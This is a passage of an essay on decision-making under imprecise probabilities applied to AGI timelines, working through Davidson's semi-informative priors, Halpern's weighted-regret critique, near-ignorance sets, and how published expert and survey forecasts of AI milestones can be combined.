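The essay's reply is weaker for contamination classes than for intervals in general, because a contamination class needs both a precise P0 and e, one more arbitrary number than the single prior it replaces. But the class also shows how wrong the best guess can be before the decision changes. A person who holds only the single prior 0.2 knows that it lies below 1/3. With the contamination class, they also know that their choice would stay the same whatever distribution received a 15% share, but not if the share were 20%.

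## A 2021 family of priors for AGI, and its reviewer's objection

A contamination class is built around a best guess, and advanced AI has no earlier arrivals on which to base one. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to construct a prior anyway. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to plan for the risks of advanced AI. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that began AI research. Since then this person has learned only how much time, labour and computing power the field has used, and that it has not produced AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

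### Every year as a trial

Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures between 1956 and 2020, the probability of AGI is 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

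He found two faults in this result. Under Laplace's rule, the founders of the field should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. Two-year trials lower the ten-year figure to 83%, and one-month trials raise it to 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's starting point with a family of beta distributions over p. A beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, which act like results seen in advance: a "virtual successes" and b virtual failures. Before any real trial, the expected value of p is a/(a + b), the first-trial probability. After n real failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

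a / (a + b + n).

Laplace's rule is the case a = b = 1. Davidson usually kept one virtual success but allowed many more virtual failures. If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/X, there are X − 1 virtual failures, and the chance of succeeding within the first X − 1 trials is 50%.

The chance of AGI by 2036 then follows from X alone.

1. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(X + n), so it fails with probability (X + n − 1)/(X + n).
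2. The probability of m further failures is the product of m such fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1).
3. The chance of at least one success in those m trials is 1 minus this, or m/(X + n + m − 1).

With n = 64 and m = 16, the chance is 16/(X + 79). This is 8.9% for X = 100, 4.2% for X = 300 and 1.5% for X = 1,000. Setting X = 2 gives Laplace's 20%.

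To choose X, Davidson looked at classes of events that resemble the development of AGI. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list omits. This class suggested a first-trial probability of about 1/300 on a conservative reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one. The historical frequency of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a value below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he had the best data on but saw as least similar to AGI, suggested about 1/170. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

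Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson counted a trial for each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers and, separately, for each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so these definitions put many more trials in the years before 2036 and give higher probabilities.

| Trial | Low inputs | Central inputs | High inputs | High inputs, counting from about 2000 |
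|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column assumes that failures before about 2000 reveal little, because an amount of computing power comparable to the brain's only became affordable around then. (For computing power, Davidson used a variant of the model in that column.)

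### From many priors to 8%

Davidson combined these priors by giving each an initial weight, and he called this set of weights a hyperprior. He then multiplied each weight by the probability its prior gave to no AGI by 2020, rescaled the weights to add up to 1, and used them to average the forecasts. If first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, the weight on 1/10 falls from 33% to 7%, and the average chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. If the weights stayed equal, it would be 9.5%.

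For his central estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. This produced an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure was 1% with more sceptical inputs and 18% with more optimistic ones. He considered both of these quite extreme, since each depends on several inputs being sceptical or optimistic together, and he stressed that the weights came from intuition.

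Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was one of the report's academic reviewers. He thought it was the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, and he had no better single estimate to offer. But he did not think a single probability could represent this kind of uncertainty. Like Ellsberg, he wanted to distinguish a well-founded probability of 1/2 from one that only reflects ignorance, and averaging over a hyperprior removes that distinction. The average would be 8% if every prior gave AGI an 8% chance, and it is also 8% when the priors range from near zero to 28%.

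Halpern also complained that the report did not connect its probabilities to any decision. He asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on the range he had given. He worried about influences that nobody had thought to include, and about ones that would change the chance of success from year to year, such as a government hostile to AI research or a military attack on a country that seemed close to AGI.

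Davidson agreed that averaging was a substantive step that suits expected utility but not every other decision rule. He said he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that comparing rules would require a list of possible actions and their value for each arrival date. This is a reasonable defence of a report about probabilities, but a reader who uses another rule has to go back to the separate priors.

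### Regret and the lowest expected value

Halpern's preferred rule builds on minimax expected regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected shortfall from the best available payoff. His version also weights the priors, but the weights make no difference when they are all equal, as in the example Davidson made up for his reply.

In that example, five probability distributions have equal weight. Four assign probability 1 to AGI being far away, and one assigns probability 1 to it being near. The choice is whether to invest in AI safety research, with the payoffs in Table 1 (3 or 0 for investing, 1 for not investing).

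| Rule | Invest | Do not invest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3/5 | 1 | Do not invest |
| Highest expected regret | 1 | 2 | Invest |
| Lowest expected value | 0 | 1 | Do not invest |

The five distributions average to a 1/5 chance that AGI is near, so the expected utility of investing is 3/5. Regret is highest for investing under the four distributions that put AGI far away, and for not investing under the fifth. Davidson called the regret rule cautious because it guards against failing to prepare when one should have. The worst-case rule, which he did not consider, is also cautious but makes the opposite choice.

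The two rules disagree because they measure losses from different starting points. Not investing yields 1 even if AGI is near, which the worst-case rule does not count as a loss. The regret rule counts it as a loss of 2, because investing would have yielded 3. If we subtract the highest entry in each column of Table 1 from every entry in that column, investing yields 0 if AGI is near and −1 if it is far, while not investing yields −2 if it is near and 0 if it is far. The worst-case rule applied to this new table gives the same choice as minimax regret applied to the original.

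Unlike the worst-case rule, regret thus does not depend on how good early AGI would be in itself, but it does depend on which other options are available. Suppose Table 1 had a third option that pays −1 if AGI is near and 3 if it is far. The highest payoff would then be 3 in both columns. The worst regret would be 3 for investing, 2 for not investing and 4 for the new option, so not investing would become the best choice, even though nobody would choose the new option. Adding an option never reverses the order of two others under the worst-case rule or expected utility.

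### Weights that change with the evidence

The weights come from work by Halpern and Samantha Leung. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung attach to each prior a number between 0 and 1, scaled so that the largest is 1. The weighted regret of an option is the highest value, over all the priors, of

(weight of the prior) × (expected regret under the prior),

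and the rule selects the option for which this is lowest. If the set has only one prior, the rule is the same as expected utility. In Davidson's example, not investing has a weighted regret of 2w, where w is the weight of the distribution that puts AGI near. The rule favours investing as long as w exceeds 1/2.

These weights differ from a hyperprior because the rule never adds them up or averages over them. Every prior in an infinite set can therefore have weight 1, even though no uniform probability distribution exists over a countably infinite set.

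When evidence comes in, the decision-maker conditions each prior on it, multiplies the prior's weight by the probability it assigned to the evidence, and then divides all the weights by the largest. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes. One prior assigns probability 1 to exactly one cupcake being broken, and another assigns probability 1 to exactly ten. The robot then learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The first prior gave this a probability of 0.9 and the second about 0.35, so the second prior's weight falls from 1 to about 0.39. Conditioning without weights would keep both priors in the set and treat them equally, and each would still assign probability 1 to its original number of broken cupcakes.

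The same calculation works for Davidson's priors. With one virtual success, the probability of 64 failures in a row is (X − 1)/(X + 63), which is 0.61 for X = 100 and 0.94 for X = 1,000. Suppose preparing is better by 19 if AGI arrives by 2036 and worse by 1 otherwise, so the indifference threshold is 1/20. If all three priors had weight 1 in 1956, the figures in 2020 are as follows.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | Weight in 2020 | Weighted regret, preparing | Weighted regret, not preparing |
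|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

The highest weighted regret is 0.99 for preparing and 1.10 for not preparing, so Halpern's rule favours preparing. A hyperprior with equal initial weights would give an average of 4.3%, below the 5% threshold, so expected utility favours not preparing. The interval from 1.5% to 8.9% includes the threshold, so under the worst-case rule the answer depends on whether the payoffs are gains (Table 1) or losses (Table 2). Halpern's objection can therefore change a decision even when the priors stay within Davidson's preferred range.

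The evidence also affects regret here by changing the weights. Without that change, the regret from not preparing would be 1.70. If preparing were better by 14 instead of 19, unweighted regret would still favour preparing, but weighted regret would not.

Halpern and Leung show that when a stable process keeps generating observations, the weights almost surely concentrate on the priors closest to that process, and the rule approaches expected utility. AGI offers much less to learn from, because every observation before it arrives is a failure. However many failures accumulate, the weight on X = 100 never falls below about a tenth of the weight on X = 1,000. Their updating method also assumes that the process stays the same over time. Halpern's remarks about governments and breakthroughs give reasons to doubt this for AGI, so they count against his method as well as Davidson's model.

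### The envelope of Davidson's family

Davidson reported averages and a range of averages, but one can also calculate the lower and upper probabilities over the priors themselves. With calendar years as trials and first-trial probabilities from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from 1.5% to 8.9%. Across all entries in his results table, it ranges from 1.5% to 28%. The upper end is well above his optimistic average of 18% because averaging pulls the extremes towards the middle.

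The hypothesis that AGI is impossible has a much larger effect on the envelope than on the average. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, giving this hypothesis 20% of the initial weight lowers Davidson's average from 4.2% to 3.2%. If the hypothesis is included as a prior in an unweighted set, the lower probability of AGI is 0, whatever the other priors are.

Leaving that hypothesis out does not secure a positive lower bound, because X could be larger than 1,000.

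| Largest X in the set | Lower probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

As X grows, 16/(X + 79) approaches 0, so the lower bound of 1.5% comes entirely from excluding values of X above 1,000. The 64 years of failure barely affect it, since with X = 1,000 they lower the chance of success within sixteen trials only from 1.6% in 1956 to 1.5% in 2020.

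Excluding those values amounts to a claim about research in general. The chance of success in the first hundred trials is 100/(X + 99), so rejecting every X above 1,000 means believing that a serious scientific field with this aim had at least a 9% chance of reaching it within a century. Davidson found it hard to justify an X above 3,000, for which the chance is about 3%. The lower limit of 9% is a judgement about which past projects resemble AGI, though many people would accept it. Davidson thought that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. A factor of three at the sceptical end moves the lower probability from 1.5% to 0.5%.

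The failures greatly lower the upper end of the range. Before 1956, the same priors allowed any probability up to 1. Since X cannot be less than 1, the probability of AGI by 2036 is now at most 16/80, or 20%, with one virtual success and calendar-year trials. The failures count against a prior that made quick success likely, but hardly at all against one that made a wait of thousands of years likely.

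The number of virtual successes also affects the bounds. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, one virtual success gives 8.9%, half of one gives 6.4%, and a tenth of one gives 2.0%. Fewer virtual successes make the prior less firm, so the estimated chance of success falls faster with each failure. Davidson rejected 0.1 because fifty failures would lower an initial 1/100 to 1/600, which he thought was too large a change.

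He also argued that replacing the beta family with another would change the result by less than a factor of two, as long as the forecaster kept the same view of how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure. The argument is plausible for the average, and he tested it with models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. It does not help with the lower bound, which depends on how wide a range of views about AGI's difficulty the set includes.

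### Starting with no opinion about the next trial

Walley proposed selecting the beta distributions by fixing the total number of virtual results, s = a + b, rather than the number of virtual successes. The share of successes can then take any value between 0 and 1. Statisticians call a set like this a near-ignorance set. Before the first trial, the probability of success ranges from 0 to 1, as it does in the vacuous set. Unlike the vacuous set, though, this set excludes very firm priors, such as one that would need thousands of failures before it changed noticeably.

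This exclusion lets the interval narrow. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial lies between 0 and s/(s + n). With n = 70, the range is 0 to 1.4% for s = 1 and 0 to 2.8% for s = 2.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures by Davidson's count, with ten more trials by the end of 2036. The chance of success in those ten trials is highest for priors in which nearly all the virtual results are successes. With these priors and s = 1, the probability of ten more failures approaches 70/80, so the chance of success approaches 12.5%. For s = 2, the probability of ten more failures approaches (70 × 71)/(80 × 81), or about 77%, so the chance of success approaches 23%.

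| Prior strength s | Chance of success in the next ten trials, after 70 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 12.5% |
| 2 | 0 to 23% |
| 3 | 0 to 33% |
| 10 | 0 to 72% |
| 100 | 0 to more than 99.9% |

The lower bound is 0 in every row, because the set always contains priors that give success a probability close to 0, and failures don't raise it. Only the upper bound is informative, and only because s is limited. If s can be any positive number, the interval is 0 to 1 again, because the set then includes priors that the evidence barely changes, like those in Vallinder's coin example.

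With the payoffs in Tables 1 and 2, an upper bound on the probability may be enough to settle the choice. For s up to 3, the whole interval lies below the threshold of 1/3 (its upper end at s = 3 is 32.7%), so not preparing is better under every prior. If the threshold were 5%, the same sets of priors would not settle the choice.

The priors that produce the upper bound are odd because they imply that, in 1956, AGI was nearly certain to arrive within a year. Davidson objected to a milder version of this problem in Laplace's rule. These priors determine the bound even if no forecaster holds them. Anyone who excludes them gets a lower upper bound, but no longer starts from near-ignorance.

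### When near-ignorance allows learning

*A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors* (Benavoli and Zaffalon, 2011) describes how wide a near-ignorance set of priors can be before it stops learning. The set must start with no opinion about the average result, data must change this, and the priors' influence must fade as data accumulate. The paper covers a broad class of statistical models, including those for yes-or-no outcomes, counts and measurements with normally distributed errors, with the standard priors for each. For yes-or-no outcomes, the initial guess may take any value between 0 and 1, but the strength of the prior must stay below some finite limit. For measurements that can be arbitrarily large, the strength must also shrink as the initial guess becomes more extreme, or an extreme enough guess could outweigh any amount of data.

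So s must be limited for data to narrow the range of expected chances under Walley's set, but the result does not determine the limit. For yes-or-no outcomes, the gap between the highest and lowest expected chance after n trials is s/(n + s). A gap below 1% after 70 trials requires an s below about 0.7.

All of this assumes that observers record the outcome of a trial correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, studied what happens when they may not. Their main example is a medical test that sometimes gives a wrong result. They proved that if the observed data have a positive probability whatever the true chances are, and this probability varies continuously with the chances, then a set of priors that was vacuous about a quantity before the data is still vacuous about it after updating. This holds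 for any error rate above zero.

Errors in recording AGI's arrival are easy to imagine, because a company might keep it secret or observers might disagree about whether a system qualifies. Suppose a year in which AGI arrived had a 1% chance of being recorded as a failure. If every trial had succeeded and the errors were independent, the probability of 70 recorded failures would be 10 to the power of −140, which is tiny but not zero. A near-ignorance set contains priors that assign such high probability to success that, even after this record, 70 mistakes remain the most probable explanation. The upper probability of success therefore stays at 1 instead of falling to the 12.5% in the table.

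Piatti and colleagues found that, when observation is perfect, both bounds on the probability of success under Walley's set of priors move only if the data contain both successes and failures. If every result is a failure, the upper bound falls below 1 and the lower bound stays at 0. Forecasts of a first arrival always have only failures as data, because the first success would end the need for the forecast.

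Benavoli and Zaffalon showed that imperfect observation causes this problem only in some models. In the class they studied, learning and near-ignorance can coexist despite observation errors if the average result can be any real number, as with normally distributed measurements, but not if it is bounded on either side, as a probability is. With beta priors, keeping the initial guess between some small positive number and 1 minus that number makes learning possible again, but gives up near-ignorance.

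Piatti and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which removing the most extreme priors restored learning, and they suggest that the distance kept from certainty could be as small as one likes. They acknowledge that any particular distance is hard to justify. They also note that analysts who ignore observation errors and use near-ignorance sets often get useful results, but they do not resolve this conflict between theory and practice. For AGI, following these analysts seems right. A forecaster does not have to take seriously a prior that explains seventy years of failure as seventy mistakes in the record, and excluding such a prior requires much less judgement than choosing the largest X.

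### Evidence outside the model

A positive lower bound on the probability of AGI by 2036 must come from evidence other than the failures, and Davidson deliberately left most of that evidence out. His imagined forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, or how much computing power AGI might need. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), which explains the framework for a wider audience, describes the choice of comparable past technologies as one of the parts that most affect the result.

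In 2021 the missing evidence seemed to make AGI in the next few years less likely. Davidson thought his near-term probabilities were too high because the AI systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. With calendar-year trials and one virtual success, counting 2026 as another failure gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 10/(X + 79), or 2.6% for X = 300.

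This calculation treats 2026 as one more year without AGI, like 1966. Forecasts published in 2026 also consider what AI systems have learned to do in the meantime, and give far higher probabilities.

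## Published AI forecasts taken as the set

Three forecasts from the AI Futures Project make a convenient set of priors because they concern the same milestone. The project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a distribution for the arrival of an "automated coder" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

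| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Halstead also gave 60% for January 2030 and 80% for January 2035. Probabilities for other dates, marked "about" below, are rough estimates from straight lines between the published points.

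| Automated coder by | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | about 30% | 10% | about 18% | 10% | 30% |
| January 2028 | about 53% | about 19% | about 30% | 19% | 53% |
| January 2029 | about 69% | about 35% | 50% | 35% | 69% |
| January 2030 | about 86% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 86% |
| January 2035 | over 90% | about 55% | 80% | 55% | over 90% |

Suppose "near" means that an automated coder arrives by January 2030. All three probabilities are above 1/3, the indifference threshold in Tables 1 and 2, so preparing is better under every prior in the set. This result does not depend on the straight lines, because Lifland and Halstead published their figures for that date and Kokotajlo's probability had already reached 50% two years earlier.

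With a cut-off of January 2028, the interval runs from about 19% to 53%, which includes the threshold of 1/3. The worst-case rule then favours not preparing in Table 1 and preparing in Table 2, so these forecasts give no clear answer to someone whose preparations would help only if an automated coder came before 2028. The lower probability rises above 1/3 only around the end of 2028. That date is rough because Lifland's published points only place his probability between 10% and 50% until January 2030.

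*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the forecasts also assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. If a decision-maker assigns probability s to a slowdown that would delay the automated coder past January 2030, Lifland's 50% becomes 0.5·(1 − s), which stays above 1/3 as long as s is below 1/3.

### One model behind three forecasts

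The three forecasters used the same computer model but chose their own parameters. A simple version of the model extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

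The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 in an internal survey, which puts the automated coder's arrival in September 2027. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With an uplift of 1.2, the automated coder arrives in May 2029, 20 months later than with an uplift of 4. By comparison, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart.

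The forecasters also influenced one another. Kokotajlo would have chosen a shorter doubling time but partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The interval from 50% to 86% therefore shows how far three colleagues disagree about the settings and limits of a common model. People who reject the model may give estimates outside that interval.

Lifland and Halstead both allowed for mistakes in the model by moving their forecasts later. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to giving 11% to 14% of the weight to a distribution with no automated coder by those dates. A contamination class with that weight would also have allowed for the possibility that the model's dates were too late.

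### The November update

By November the forecasters had evidence of an error in that other direction. After eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI now caused about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

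Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that the August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive. The upper probability over the three versions of the model was therefore below 4%, but on METR's figures the event happened within three months. Taking the most extreme of several forecasts gave little protection here, because all of them underestimated the same thing.

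The November forecasts concern a different milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company reaches when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance before 2029, so none of them can have given more than a 50% chance by the end of 2027. The probability interval for this milestone by that date has moved from below 50% to above it.

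The new forecasts add a constraint to the August table. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably also replace its programmers, so the automated coder should come no later. Anyone who gives the AI researcher more than 50% by January 2028 should therefore give the automated coder at least as much. For the authors, this settles the choice that the August forecasts left open, and preparing is now better in both tables. A high probability for an automated coder, however, puts no lower limit on the probability of an AI researcher.

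Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He also thought people were treating METR's report as news even though AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Adding his forecast to the set would bring the lower probability for 2027 below 50%, but probably not below 1/3.

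The forecasters named METR's report as their biggest single source of evidence, so an error in it could affect all of their forecasts. The 80% figure is a guess that METR described as very uncertain. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change of pace. The forecasters' median dates for the AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. They used several methods, but most of these extrapolate from recent progress at Anthropic.

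### Probability boxes

A forecaster usually publishes a few points on a cumulative curve, which gives the probability of arrival by each date. A natural way to combine several such curves is to take the lowest and highest values at each date and allow any cumulative curve that stays between them. Risk analysts call the result a probability box, or p-box.

The box contains every forecaster's distribution and every mixture of them, but it usually contains other distributions too. For example, a payoff might be 1 if an automated coder arrives in 2028 or 2029, and 0 otherwise. Based on the August table, the probability of arrival in those two years is about 33% for Kokotajlo, 31% for Lifland and 30% for Halstead. The payoff's expected value therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.33 across the three forecasts and their mixtures.

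The box requires only that the cumulative probability be between 19% and 53% in January 2028 and between 50% and 86% in January 2030, with similar limits in between. A curve that rises from 19% to 86% over those two years gives a 67% probability of arrival within them. The box also allows a curve that stays at 50% throughout, which gives a probability of zero. The expected value of the payoff therefore ranges from 0 to 0.67 over the box, although the forecasters nearly agree on that value.

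For a single cut-off date, the box and the forecasts give the same interval. They also give the same lowest and highest expected values for any payoff that only rises or only falls as the arrival date gets later, because Lifland's curve is the lowest of the three at every date in the table and Kokotajlo's is the highest. If two forecasters' curves crossed, the lower edge of the box would follow one curve up to the crossing and the other after it. That edge would be a distribution nobody had proposed, and a payoff that falls with time could have a lower envelope below its expected value under every forecast.

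A box suits someone who trusts the forecasters' broad ranges but not the shapes of their curves. It needs only two curves, so it is easy to compute with and publish. But a plan that works only if AI arrives in a particular window may look worthless under the box even when every forecaster gives that window a reasonable chance.

### One sceptic and the average

Suppose a fourth forecaster gives the automated coder a 2% chance of arriving by January 2030. The lower probability falls from 50% to 2%, regardless of the other three forecasts. The worst-case rule now favours not preparing in Table 1, but it still favours preparing in Table 2 because the upper probability is still 86%. A single high forecast could likewise change the rule's choice in Table 2 if everyone else gave early arrival a low probability.

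Adding the sceptic lowers the average forecast from 65% to 49%, which is still above the threshold. If a hundred forecasters had an average of 65.3%, adding the sceptic would lower it only to 64.7%, but the lower probability would still be at most 2%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compared the ordinary average of two forecasts, 1% and 10%, with their geometric mean of odds, then repeated the comparison with 0.1% in place of 1%. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability.

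| Way of combining | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Lower probability | 1% | 0.1% |

A tenfold change in the lower forecast barely changes the ordinary average. It changes the geometric mean a lot, and Adamczewski recommended that mean only when extreme forecasts can be taken at face value. The lower probability changes by the full factor of ten, so using it requires even more trust in extreme forecasts. But people who write 0.1% on a questionnaire may mean little more than "very unlikely".

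Adamczewski's analysis of a 2023 survey of AI researchers shows what would happen if every respondent were included in the set. For nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to their answers gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0 or 1, so the set would be close to vacuous. Keeping only the middle half of the curves still leaves an interval of 1% to 60% for full automation of work by 2048, and 25% to 100% by 2103. Both intervals include 1/3.

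Dropping the outer half of the respondents has no firmer basis than choosing a contamination share. Averages involve a similar but less visible choice. Adamczewski found that this survey's ordinary average was close to the geometric mean after raising forecasts below about 10% to 10% and lowering those above about 90% to 90%. He called this an extreme level of distrust, especially since the survey had asked some respondents for the years at which they would give 10% and 90%.

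### A broad distribution or an imprecise one

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a different lesson from disagreement among forecasters, arguing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that people should have a single, very wide distribution. He argued that well-informed people differ so much that confidence in a narrow range of years would mean giving almost no chance to some equally competent people being right. Many of the experts also have wide distributions. Ord suggested that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, whose medians differed greatly but whose curves overlapped, would be a reasonable choice.

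Ord defined transformative AI loosely as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad. His median arrival date was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and he gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He wanted governments to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He also warned against using uncertainty as an excuse to plan for whichever date one prefers.

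Some critics of precise forecasts think even a wide distribution is too precise. One of them, in an exchange with the AI 2027 forecasters, described trying to choose a median and seeing no reason to prefer 40 years to 50. The critic would keep distributions with medians of 40 years, 50 years and anything in between, but still thought the pace of progress gave some reason to prefer a median of 2030 to one of 2060. On this view, a forecaster who is unsure of a median should publish a range of distributions.

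A wide distribution expresses doubt about the date, but still gives each cut-off a single exact probability. Ord's distribution gives a 20% probability of arrival within the next five years, so someone who shared it would not prepare for arrival that soon in either table. If the critic thought that any probability from 10% to 40% was equally defensible, the worst-case rule would favour preparing in Table 2.

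Adding Ord's mixture, or any other mixture, to the forecasts it mixes would not change the result of the worst-case rule. The mixture adds only the weights, and the main dispute is whether they can be justified. Ord gives the experts substantial weight on the grounds that each has a fair chance of seeing further than the others. This rules out a weight near zero for any of them, but it does not determine whether the weight should be, say, 20% or 40%.

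Someone with a single wide distribution can still hedge. If the first million spent on preparing for early AI does more good than the tenth, the same is probably true of preparing for late AI, so maximising expected utility will split the money between the two. Ord's practical advice therefore doesn't require a set of priors. A set matters when the choice is close enough to depend on the weights.

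### Forecasts of different events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The panel's forecasts from April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), look sceptical. The median expert gave an 80% probability to AGI before 2100. If it comes this century, the median expert gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

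Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption and gives probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Adding the panel's figures unchanged to the August set would reduce the lower probability for January 2030 from 50% to less than 20%, and the set would no longer determine the choice.

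The panel was forecasting a different event from the arrival of an automated coder. For the panel's question to resolve, more than half the panellists must agree that a commercially available system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An automated coder needs to satisfy only the leading AI company, which may be using it privately, and only for software.

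The panel's forecast is therefore compatible with an automated coder in 2027. A system that met the panel's definition could probably also replace programmers, so its 20% for 2039 implies at least about 20% for an automated coder by then. The panel might give this easier milestone 25% or 95%. Using 20% as its forecast for an automated coder would mistake a difference in definitions for pessimism about coding.

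Definitions can affect AI forecasts more than differences of opinion do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared two questions from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median year was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Forecasters still disagree when the definition is fixed. Sarma and colleagues noted that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A set of priors can represent that disagreement only if all its priors are about the same event.

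### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

Even one person's forecast of one event can depend on how the question is worded. The surveys of AI researchers asked half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half for the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points out that both questions are about the same cumulative probability curve, yet the answers differed for every event in the survey. The forecasting literature offered no clear guidance on which wording was more accurate.

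The 2023 survey shows the size of the effect. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the typical answers to the two forms of the question were as follows.

| Asked for a year: median answer | Asked for a probability: median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% within 40 years |

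The chance reaches 50% after 20 years in one column and after 40 in the other. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, fitted a curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, a date that combines two groups who gave noticeably different answers.

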